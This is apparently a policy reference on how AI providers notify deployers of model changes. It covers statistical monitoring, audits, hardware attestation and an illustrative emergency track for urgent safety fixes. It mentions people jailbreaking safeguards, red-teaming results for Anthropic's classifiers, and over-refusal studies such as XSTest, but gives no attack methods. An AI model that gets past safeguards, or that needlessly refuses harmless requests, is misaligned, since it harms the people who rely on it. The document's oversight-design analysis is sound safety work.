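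When the estimate for a change is above the threshold, a rule could avoid some of these disputes by requiring the provider to show that the change was below it. The provider has all the old versions and can run large tests more cheaply than anyone else.

### False alarms

A 5% risk of a false alarm is tolerable for one test but not for a monitoring programme. If a regulator tests 50 unchanged endpoints once each, it will get 2.5 false alarms on average and has a 92% chance of getting at least one. If it repeats the tests every day for a year, it will get more than 900.

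Log-probability tracking found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, 50 endpoints would have about 43 changes a year. The regulator's false alarms would outnumber its real ones by about 20 to one, so providers would soon have good reason to ignore its letters.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 50 tests, each result must be strong enough to occur by chance only once in 1,000 tests, which lowers the risk of any false alarm in the batch to 5% or less. This requires a larger sample. Detecting the rise in refusals from 2% to 4% would now take about 2,480 prompts per version.

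Gao and colleagues used this correction when they combined results from three sets of prompts. They repeated each test on ten samples and failed an endpoint only if at least half the results were positive. Chauvin and colleagues used a stricter rule for log-probability tracking, counting a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. They had no list of real changes to check against, so they accepted that they would miss some.

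*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* uses *e-values* for monitoring that runs indefinitely. An e-value is a measure of evidence that the tester can update after each new sample. Unlike an ordinary test, this method lets the tester check the results at any time without raising the overall risk of a false alarm.

A regulator could also use a cheap, sensitive monitor to decide where to look, then run a larger test before contacting the provider. It would still have to save the old model's answers to a broad set of prompts in advance, since that model might no longer be available once the monitor flagged a possible change.

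### Matching a model to its safety evaluation

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether the model it used last month was the one that passed the provider's safety tests. It would need records linking the evaluated model to the one that answers requests, which Abraham and Bucknall call a *chain of custody*. They found that none of the nine providers in their Scorecard let an outsider match an API response to a published evaluation.

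Seven of the nine publish numerical safety results, but these often refer to a family of models instead of one fixed version. For example, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5 gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the company's API offered a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07. Abraham and Bucknall could not tell from the document which snapshot had produced which scores.

Anthropic came closest. Its document for Claude Opus 4.7 says the company tested the final released snapshot, which customers can call by name. However, some of the dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal versions, including ones without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but it means that not every result describes the model customers use.

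Even if a model has a precise name, nothing in an API response proves that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind that name are the ones the provider tested. Different services can also run the same model differently. Microsoft's Azure turns on content filters by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have, so an evaluation of GPT-5 on one service may not apply to the other. None of the seven providers with both an API and a chatbot disclosed which snapshot the chatbot was using.

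Techniques for identifying models are of limited help here. One of them, LLMmap, can tell 42 model versions apart with more than 95% accuracy using eight prompts. But *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that such methods are meant to detect when one model has been substituted for another. The hospital's problem is that the model's configuration may have drifted since the evaluation, even though its name is the same and the provider considers it the same model.

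### What hashes, hardware, logs and inspections can prove

A provider that wanted to close this gap has several options, which prove different things.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash | Two files are identical | Whether the servers ran that file |
| Hardware attestation | Which software and weights a protected chip loaded | Parts of the service that run elsewhere, such as routing |
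| Audited change log | What the provider recorded, and that nobody altered it later | Changes that nobody recorded |
| Inspection | How the service was set up that day, and how staff made past decisions | Changes before or after the visit that left no trace |

A *content hash* is a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different code, and a provider can publish the hash of a model's weights without revealing the weights. The hosting company Replicate already identifies each version of a model this way and keeps old versions available. Abraham and Bucknall call this the strongest link they found between a model's name and the model itself. The link still depends on Replicate running the version it says it is running.

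*Hardware attestation* removes some of that reliance. Certain chips can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner can't alter, and produce a signed record of what they loaded. A customer compares the record with a published hash. Cai and colleagues tried this with a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip. The sealed system produced about 3% fewer tokens per second than an ordinary one when handling 64 requests at once, and the first token took 16% longer to arrive. The slowdown might be different for a frontier model spread across many chips.

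Attestation would be most useful if it covered the system prompt and classifiers as well as the weights. The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and somebody independent has to examine the software, because the hash identifies the software but doesn't show whether it is any good. A mathematical proof that a given model produced a given answer would remove the need to trust the hardware, but each proof takes several minutes even for a model with 13 billion parameters.

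An auditor with access to the weights could also rerun a sample of real requests. *DiFR* (2025) describes how to do this with the same random seed, the starting number that determines the model's random choices, so that the auditor can compare answers token by token instead of comparing two large sets of answers.

For most changes to a hosted service, a *change log* is probably the most practical evidence. Engineers' tools would automatically record each change to the live service, and any later edit to the record would leave a trace. An auditor would pick some entries and check whether the provider had put them in the right tier and sent the notices. The log could miss changes made outside the usual tools. If outside monitoring detects a clear shift on a day with no log entry, the auditor knows where to start.

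*Inspection* can fill in what the log leaves out. Auditors can compare the live configuration with the recorded one and ask engineers why they thought a change was minor. They can also ask whether anyone disagreed, as some of OpenAI's staff did before the release of the flattering version of GPT-4o. API testing would not reveal such disagreement.

### How thorough an audit should be

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit for frontier AI companies. The lowest takes weeks and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that it would cost $300,000 to $600,000. The second takes months, costs $1 million or more, and includes interviews, internal records and a statistical check that the deployed model matches the audited one. The top two involve continuous monitoring and cost several million dollars a year. At the highest level, which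 they consider infeasible today, auditors could detect a company that was trying to deceive them.

These estimates are for audits of a company's overall safety and security. An audit of change notices alone should cost less, and something like the second level seems about right. Audits at that level can expose careless work and selective reporting of test results, which are the most likely problems with a notification duty. Audits at the lowest level would leave the provider's account mostly unchecked.

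Audit results also go out of date, sometimes within days. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each certificate should list the model version and safety settings it covers, and that it should lapse or drop to a lower status when these change materially. They admit that there is no agreed definition of a material change yet. A tiered notification duty would supply one, since a Tier 3 or 4 notice could automatically trigger a review of the certificate.

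They also warn against letting companies choose and pay their own auditors, a practice that has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries. An auditor that hopes for next year's contract has a reason to agree with the company that a change was minor.

### Contracts that restrict testing

Outside testers may not be allowed to do any of this. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Cohere explicitly forbids benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict using their services to develop competing products, which is vaguer but could discourage a researcher who also builds models. Cohere had the second-highest transparency score, so a company can publish a lot about its models while forbidding others to check it.

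Providers sometimes enforce such terms. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under its clause on competing products, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Technical limits can also hinder monitoring. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which makes one-token monitoring there more expensive.

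Providers have legitimate reasons for some of these limits. A provider doesn't want rivals to train their models on its answers, and a researcher probing for dangerous behaviour can look like somebody trying to misuse the model. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) accepts that providers wrote many of their terms to deter malicious users, but argues that the same terms, and the account suspensions that enforce them, also hold back safety research. The providers' concerns hardly apply to a monitor that sends the letter "x" once an hour, but they apply more to a large set of questions about weapons, which a regulator might need for Tier 4.

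Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who benchmark models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. Excluding commercial testers would be a mistake for a notification duty, which is meant to protect deployers. A bank that checks whether its supplier changed a model, for example, has a commercial purpose. A ban on using the results to train a competing model would address providers' main worry more directly. Testers should notify the provider only after the test, so that it can't prepare.

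The version Brundage and colleagues favour would protect testers from account suspensions as well as lawsuits, provided they follow responsible disclosure practices and break no other laws. Auditors may need protection too, because a company whose share price fell after an honest report could bring a lawsuit that ruins a small audit firm. Providers could offer much of this protection in their terms of service without waiting for a law.

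### Penalties for choosing too low a tier

A provider can release an update sooner by putting it in too low a tier. Suppose releasing 30 days early is worth $2 million to the provider, and the chance of detection is one in ten. A fine would have to exceed $20 million to make under-classifying unprofitable. If better monitoring raised the chance to one in two, any fine above $4 million would be enough. Spending on detection can therefore replace very large fines, which regulators may be reluctant to impose.

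Rewards for whistleblowers, which Brundage and colleagues recommend for the most demanding audits, could considerably raise the odds of catching a change that was undeclared or put in the wrong tier. Engineers will know about changes to prompts and classifiers that no outside test would detect.

But heavy fines for every wrong tier would backfire. Anthropic's instruction to write less looked minor in its first tests, and a provider that feared a $20 million fine for such a mistake might put everything in Tier 3 and send deployers too many early notices. It might also stop running broad tests, because without them it couldn't have known that a change was serious. A provider that makes an honest mistake should only have to correct the tier, notify deployers at once and restore the old version where possible. Large fines make more sense when a provider hid a change or left out test results it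 had.

If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors in other fields draw an *adverse inference*, meaning that they assume the worst. The same rule for missing evidence would put a change without a log entry or adequate test results in Tier 3 until the provider showed otherwise, so a provider would gain nothing by not testing.

If a provider repeatedly puts changes in too low a tier, a regulator could suspend for a year its right to choose its own tiers and make every change except urgent fixes wait 30 days. A very rich company might readily accept a fine, but it would find it harder to accept a month's delay on its updates while its competitors released theirs on time.

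## Urgent safety fixes

A safety patch can't always wait for the normal notice period, but releasing one without warning can break a product that people depend on. An exception for urgent fixes therefore needs limits on what qualifies and rules on what developers must tell deployers and when.

### Speed and secrecy

If some users have found a way around a model's safeguards and are getting help with a chemical weapon, announcing the fix early gives them extra time. Other people also learn from the notice that the weakness exists, and perhaps where to look for it.

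Many urgent fixes can be disclosed without helping anyone cause harm. If a model starts encouraging users' delusions, for example, the provider should act quickly, but telling people about the problem wouldn't make it easier to misuse the model. A provider would need a reason other than preventing misuse to keep such a fix secret.

Secrecy also matters less once the fix is live. When a company publishes a patch for ordinary software, attackers can study it to find the flaw and then attack people who haven't installed it. The provider of a hosted model can patch it for all customers at once. The provider may still have some reason to be discreet, since the patch may be incomplete, or the same trick may work on an older snapshot or a competitor's model.

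The fix can also do harm. For example, if a poison-control centre uses a model to summarise treatment advice, a new filter against chemical weapons could block its questions about pesticides. Since a refusal can arrive in the same form as a normal answer, the centre's software might not detect it. The centre needs to know that questions about poisons may now fail, but not how the attackers got past the safeguards.

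### Stronger warnings on drugs

A US rule lets drug companies strengthen a label warning, make dosing instructions safer or remove false claims as soon as they file the change with the FDA, according to the eCFR. The change must reflect newly acquired information, and companies generally can't use the rule to weaken a warning.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) concerned a company that had not used this freedom. Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic with a migraine in 2000. A physician assistant tried to inject Phenergan, Wyeth's anti-nausea drug, directly into a vein. The drug reached an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm. The label warned of gangrene if the drug entered an artery, but gave no specific warning about injecting it directly into a vein, which is much riskier than using a drip.

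A Vermont jury found Wyeth liable. Wyeth argued that it could not have satisfied both FDA, which had approved its label, and the state's law on warnings. The Court disagreed, because Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for FDA. Evidence showed at least 20 earlier amputations, and the Court noted that even a new analysis of old data can count as newly acquired information. The manufacturer, not FDA, is responsible for keeping its warnings adequate. Wyeth had no "clear evidence" that FDA would have rejected the change, which would have allowed it to escape liability.

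The Court later made that defence more precise. Merck's original 1995 label for Fosamax, an osteoporosis drug, did not mention a risk of unusual thigh fractures. In 2008 the company asked FDA to let it add a reference to such fractures, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht* (2019). FDA refused, and patients sued. Under the 2019 ruling, a manufacturer must show that it fully informed FDA of the reasons for the warning and that FDA told the manufacturer it would not approve the change, according to SCOTUSblog's *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht*. A judge, not a jury, decides whether this happened.

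Merck's defence still failed when the case went back to a federal appeals court. FDA's refusal letter did not make clear whether the agency doubted that the drug caused the fractures or only objected to Merck's wording, which referred to stress fractures. Winston & Strawn's *Supreme Court Has a Chance to Re-Clarify Albrecht Impossibility Preemption Test* explains that the appeals court resolved this ambiguity in the patients' favour. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in June 2025.

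Federal law treats pesticide labels differently from drug labels. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that federal law bars claims that a pesticide's label should have carried a cancer warning if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved the label without one, as Hjelmaas explains in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*. The pesticide statute expressly overrides such claims under state law, but the drug statute doesn't. The government had also argued that pesticide companies, unlike drug companies, need approval before changing a hazard warning, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Grapples With Roundup® Federal Preemption*. FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Backs Monsanto in Fight Against Roundup Warning Claims* concludes that the ruling doesn't directly change the law for branded drugs.

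These cases suggest that a notification duty with no emergency exception could give AI providers a useful defence, though none of them decides what a provider would owe to someone its model harmed. A provider that knew of a danger and did nothing for 30 days could argue that the law had made it wait. That argument would be much weaker if the law clearly allowed an immediate fix.

The comparison is limited because a stronger warning leaves the drug unchanged, so a doctor with good reason to prescribe it still can. A stricter filter makes the model less useful to people who rely on it. The nearest equivalent to a drug warning would be a message telling deployers about a danger, which a provider could send without changing the model. Fear of lawsuits might also push providers towards filters that block too much.

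### Patches for devices and other software

FDA treats cybersecurity patches for medical devices more leniently than most changes to drugs. In its 2016 guidance on devices already in use, FDA asks manufacturers to judge how easily somebody could exploit a flaw and how badly that could hurt patients, then classify the risk as either controlled or uncontrolled.

A medical device manufacturer can usually ship a routine patch without FDA review or a separate report if the risk is controlled. Makers of the highest-risk devices mention these patches in a periodic report. A security change that significantly affects how the device works may still need review. RAPS's *FDA replaces cybersecurity guidance* lists new encryption methods and new ways of delivering updates as possible examples.

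A flaw that poses an uncontrolled risk calls for faster action. FDA will not enforce its normal reporting rule if nobody is known to have been seriously hurt, the manufacturer belongs to a group that shares information about threats, and it meets two deadlines. Within 30 days of learning of the flaw, it must tell customers about the flaw and how to protect themselves in the meantime. Within 60 days, it must distribute a tested fix. In one of FDA's examples, a manufacturer has no patch ready, so it tells hospitals to disconnect the device from their networks until one arrives.

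FDA expects manufacturers to warn customers before a fix exists, because customers can act on the warning. Some deployers of AI models could also act on an early warning, by switching off a risky tool or having a person check the answers. FDA also advises that a protective measure should not create more risk to the device's safety and performance than the original flaw. That would be a good test for an AI model's filter that might cut off a poison-control centre.

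The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets shorter deadlines for connected products such as routers, browsers and smart toys. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it reports in three stages:

1. Within 24 hours, it sends an early warning to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.
2. Within 72 hours, it describes the general nature of the flaw, any measures it has taken, and what users can do.
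3. Within 14 days of a fix becoming available, it sends a final report on the flaw's severity, its impact and the fix.

The manufacturer must also inform affected users, but the Act sets no deadline in hours. If the manufacturer is too slow, the national team can inform them instead. These reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, and the rules on product design follow in December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. A trick for getting past a chatbot's safeguards probably would not count as a flaw under the Act, so the Act is useful here mostly as a model for staged reporting.

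The Act also lets the national team delay passing a report to its counterparts in other countries if there are good security reasons. A manufacturer normally publishes details of a flaw once a fix is available, but the European Union's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* allow it to wait until users have had the chance to install the fix if publishing sooner would do more harm than good. Sending a report does not by itself increase the manufacturer's liability, which removes one reason not to report.

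### Can a provider separate safety from everything else?

The Act requires manufacturers to provide security updates separately from new features "where technically feasible". Users should not have to accept a redesigned product just to close a security hole. For AI models, this requirement could refer to how the provider packages a fix or to what the fix does.

A provider can nearly always release an urgent safety fix separately from other changes. If it needs to block a weapons-related request today, it can add a filter without also releasing a new writing style or a cheaper default setting. If it does release those changes at the same time, they should go through the normal notification tiers.

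Changing only a model's safety is much harder than closing a security hole in ordinary software, which a company can often do without removing anything its customers use. In a model, the dangerous ability may also be the useful one. For example, knowing how a poison affects the body helps both a poisoner and a toxicologist. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* encourages providers to develop methods that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities, but acknowledges that this takes more technical effort than less precise methods.

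The Act's rules on automatic updates also take disruption into account. Products should generally install security updates automatically, but users must be able to postpone them or opt out. The requirement doesn't cover components built into other companies' products, or products for professional networks where an automatic update could interfere with operations. A hosted model used by a hospital resembles both of these exceptions. But a hospital that postpones a patch on its own equipment mainly endangers itself and its patients, whereas an unpatched model could help an attacker harm anyone. Deployers therefore have a weaker case for postponing a fix against misuse than one that only protects their own users.

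### What safety fixes do to harmless requests

Anthropic has published unusually detailed measurements of a safety filter's side effects. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content and had a language model generate training examples from it. They then trained two classifiers on these examples, one that checks what users send and one that checks the answer as the model writes it.

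An early version of the classifiers withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts to break it, but it refused too many harmless requests and took too much computing power to run. The team then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 artificial attacks. Of these, 86% succeeded against the unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. On real traffic, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and the computing power needed rose by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic while using much less computing power.

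These averages are reassuring for most deployers but less so for a poison-control centre. If chemistry and biology questions made up 2% of all requests and accounted for the whole 0.38-point rise in refusals, the filter would refuse an extra 19% of those questions. A provider should report a fix's effect on refusals in the subjects closest to the danger as well as the overall refusal rate.

A system prompt can have a larger effect. Röttger and colleagues designed *XSTest* in 2023 to identify models that refuse harmless questions because they sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of the test's 250 safe questions outright with its original system prompt, compared with 14% without it. A provider that adds a strict instruction to the prompt in an emergency could therefore cause many needless refusals, though it can remove the instruction just as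 quickly.

Safety training can have similar effects. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi and colleagues found that a few hundred safety examples, about 3% of the training data, made a model substantially safer. But with too many examples, models began refusing safe questions that resembled unsafe ones. Today's frontier models are far more capable than the ones in these two studies and may wrongly refuse fewer safe questions, so the figures are better evidence that these errors can happen than of how often they happen in frontier models.

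### Filters first, retraining later

Retraining is rarely the best first response to an emergency. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) was an early attempt to list the alternatives. A provider can restrict particular users, limit how often people can use the model, restrict what it can do, prohibit certain uses, or shut it down. The provider can also combine measures, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. The table roughly compares some of these options with retraining.

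| Fix | Likely speed | Main cost to deployers | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the accounts involved | Minutes | None, unless the provider suspends the wrong customer | Restore the accounts |
| Turn off a tool | Minutes | Products that use the tool stop working | Turn it back on |
| Add a filter | Hours | Harmless requests on related subjects fail | Remove or narrow the filter |
| Restore an earlier version | Hours to a day | Deployers lose improvements they have adapted to | Switch forward again |
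| Retrain the model | Days to weeks | Almost any behaviour may change | Restore the old weights, if deployers haven't already adapted to the new ones |

A provider can usually give the normal 30 days' notice of retrained weights, because it can retrain the model while the filter is in place. Retraining has some advantages over a filter. People may eventually find a way around a filter, and a filter has to classify a request with little information about who sent it. A retrained model might learn to answer a question about symptoms while refusing one about production.

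O'Brien, Ee and Williams also recommend that providers establish in advance, with the companies that use their models, that they may take such measures. A company that knows it might lose access to a tool at short notice can plan how to work without it.

### Fixes to pinned snapshots

A fix applied only to the newest version won't stop attackers from calling an older one. The problem gets worse if deployers gain the right to keep snapshots for a year or more, because the provider then has more old versions to protect.

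A filter is again the easiest solution. It runs outside the model, so the provider can put it in front of every snapshot without changing any weights. But the deployer's snapshot will still behave differently than it did in testing. To make this visible, the provider could give its safeguards their own version number and return it with each answer. A deployer could then record that it tested snapshot A with safeguards 12 and is now getting snapshot A with safeguards 13.

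If only retraining will fix the problem, the provider should release the repaired model under a new name and withdraw the old one early, instead of putting new weights behind the old name. A few deployers might have a good case for keeping the old version for a while. For example, a hospital whose only users are its own staff could accept closer monitoring in return for keeping it.

The provider also has to fix or withdraw copies of the model on other companies' platforms. In an emergency, a delay like Amazon Bedrock's in withdrawing Claude 3 Haiku could leave the dangerous version available. If the provider has published the weights, it can't fix copies people have already downloaded.

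### An illustrative emergency track

The rules below are original to this reference, and their deadlines are only examples. The staged reporting comes from the Cyber Resilience Act, and the practice of acting immediately and reviewing afterwards comes from drug labelling.

A fix qualifies for the emergency track if it meets four conditions:

- The provider has specific evidence of a dangerous behaviour or a route to misuse in the live service.
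- Serious harm is likely if the provider waits for the normal notice period.
- The fix is the least disruptive one that the provider can release in time.
- The release contains no other changes.

A named senior employee outside the product team must confirm this in writing before release. The provider also saves the old configuration and the relevant logs so somebody can check the decision later. The track then runs as follows.

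| Deadline | Who hears | What the provider tells them |
|---|---|---|
| When the fix goes live | All affected deployers, and the regulator | Which models and which part of the service changed, which subjects may see more refusals, and whom to contact |
| 24 hours | Critical deployers, in confidence | Test results for their field, workarounds, and how to ask for an exemption |
| 72 hours | The regulator | The evidence for each of the four conditions |
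| 14 days | The public | The reason for the fix and its measured side effects, without instructions for the attack |
| 30 days | All affected deployers | What will replace the emergency fix |

*Critical deployers* are those whose failure could endanger lives or essential services. They would register in advance, because a provider can't sort through thousands of customers during an emergency. The regulator could let the provider postpone the public report by 30 days at a time if the report would still help attackers. If people can't exploit the danger, the provider should explain the fix in its first notice.

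The regulator reviews the emergency label within the 30 days. If the fix didn't qualify, the provider must restore the old behaviour where that is safe and give the notice it should have given. If the fix did qualify, its exemption from notice still expires on day 30. The fix itself doesn't end automatically, because removing a filter could bring the danger back. By day 30, the provider must have either withdrawn the fix or announced it as a lasting change under the ordinary tiers.

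### One fix, hour by hour

In this invented case, an outside researcher reports a way to get a provider's model to help with a toxic chemical.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday, 09:00 | The provider receives the report |
| 11:00 | Staff reproduce the problem, find three accounts using the method, and suspend them |
| 12:00 | A senior safety officer confirms in writing that a filter would meet the four conditions |
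| 14:00 | Engineers test the filter on attacks and on 5,000 harmless requests |
| 15:00 | The filter goes live for every snapshot and on partner platforms; deployers receive the first notice |
| 15:05 | A poison-control centre's software reads the notice and sends questions about poisons to staff |
| 19:00 | The provider gives the centre its test results in confidence, and the centre asks for an exemption |
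| Tuesday, 10:00 | The provider exempts the centre's account from the filter and monitors the account closely |
| Thursday, 15:00 | The regulator has received the evidence, and the provider releases a narrower filter |
| Day 14 | The provider publishes its report |
| Day 23 | The provider gives seven days' notice that the narrower filter will stay |
| Day 30 | The emergency status ends |

Of the 5,000 harmless requests in the 14:00 test, 100 concern poisons. The filter raises refusals among these from 3 to 21 and doesn't change refusals among the rest. The overall refusal rate rises by less than 0.4 points, but the centre can expect the model to refuse about a fifth of its questions. With only 100 such requests, the margin of error is about eight points, so the provider should describe this estimate as provisional.

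The centre still spends most of a day without its normal tool. It copes because it reads notices automatically and has staff who can take over. If the notice had arrived the next morning, the centre might have spent the night with a tool that sometimes failed without explanation.

### False emergencies

Judging by real cases, the four conditions would sort most changes sensibly. OpenAI's repair of GPT-4o would have qualified as an emergency fix, with no reason to keep the details confidential. Anthropic's instruction telling Claude to write less would not have qualified, because nobody was in danger. A hidden restriction like the one in Claude Fable 5 would have failed even if Anthropic had shown that the risk was urgent, because the emergency track requires notice to deployers when the fix goes live.

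Frequent small fixes are harder to classify. People keep finding new ways around safeguards, and a provider may need to adjust its filters every few days. Treating every adjustment as an emergency would send deployers too many alerts and give the regulator too many emergency labels to review, but requiring seven days' notice for each one would let attackers keep using a known workaround for at least another week.

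The FDA's treatment of routine patches suggests a solution. A provider could agree on limits in advance, such as one extra refusal per 1,000 harmless requests overall and one per 100 in any sensitive subject. Filter updates that stay within those limits, measured against the last version the provider announced, would need only an entry in the public log. This would relax the illustrative Tier 2, but only for updates that deployers would barely notice.

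Like the rule on drug warnings, the emergency track should also let a provider add a safeguard but not weaken one. The exception would be removing its own emergency fix, because that returns deployers to a version they already know.

### Leaks

Every confidential notice could leak. If a provider tells 40 critical deployers and each has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 33%. Choosing recipients carefully helps, but leaving out anything an attacker could use protects better. The poison-control centre needs a list of affected subjects and some test results, neither of which explains how to get past the safeguards.

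Even from a list of subjects, attackers can infer roughly what the provider is worried about. But once the fix is live everywhere, the list adds little, because anyone with an account can discover a new filter by asking questions and seeing which ones fail. If the provider can't yet protect an old snapshot or a partner's platform, it has a better case for describing the subjects in vaguer terms until it can.

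The regulator will hold the most sensitive material, including evidence of the attack. The Cyber Resilience Act addresses a similar risk by requiring ENISA to share information about unfixed flaws only with people who need it. An AI regulator would need safeguards at least as strong, and the provider could keep working examples of the attack on its own premises for inspectors to see.

### Deployers who can't react in time

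A small clinic with no technical staff can't act on a notice that arrives at three in the morning, so the product has to fail safely by itself.

Providers could mark refusals caused by an emergency fix with a distinct code. A deployer's software could then show a plain message or pass the request to a person, instead of treating the refusal as an answer. Intermediaries that sell finished products to clinics would build this fallback once for all their customers. Deployers need a fallback like this anyway, because a hosted model can also go offline without warning.

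For a few deployers, even a safe failure may do too much harm. The provider could apply the fix first to new and anonymous accounts, where misuse is hardest to trace, and a few hours later to registered critical deployers with known users. Attackers might steal an account that is still waiting for the fix, so the provider would have to watch those accounts closely and be ready to cut them off. It would also have to compare the risks case by case. Delaying the fix by six hours for a poison-control centre probably does less harm than a sudden loss of service, but that is less likely if attackers are already using the centre's account.
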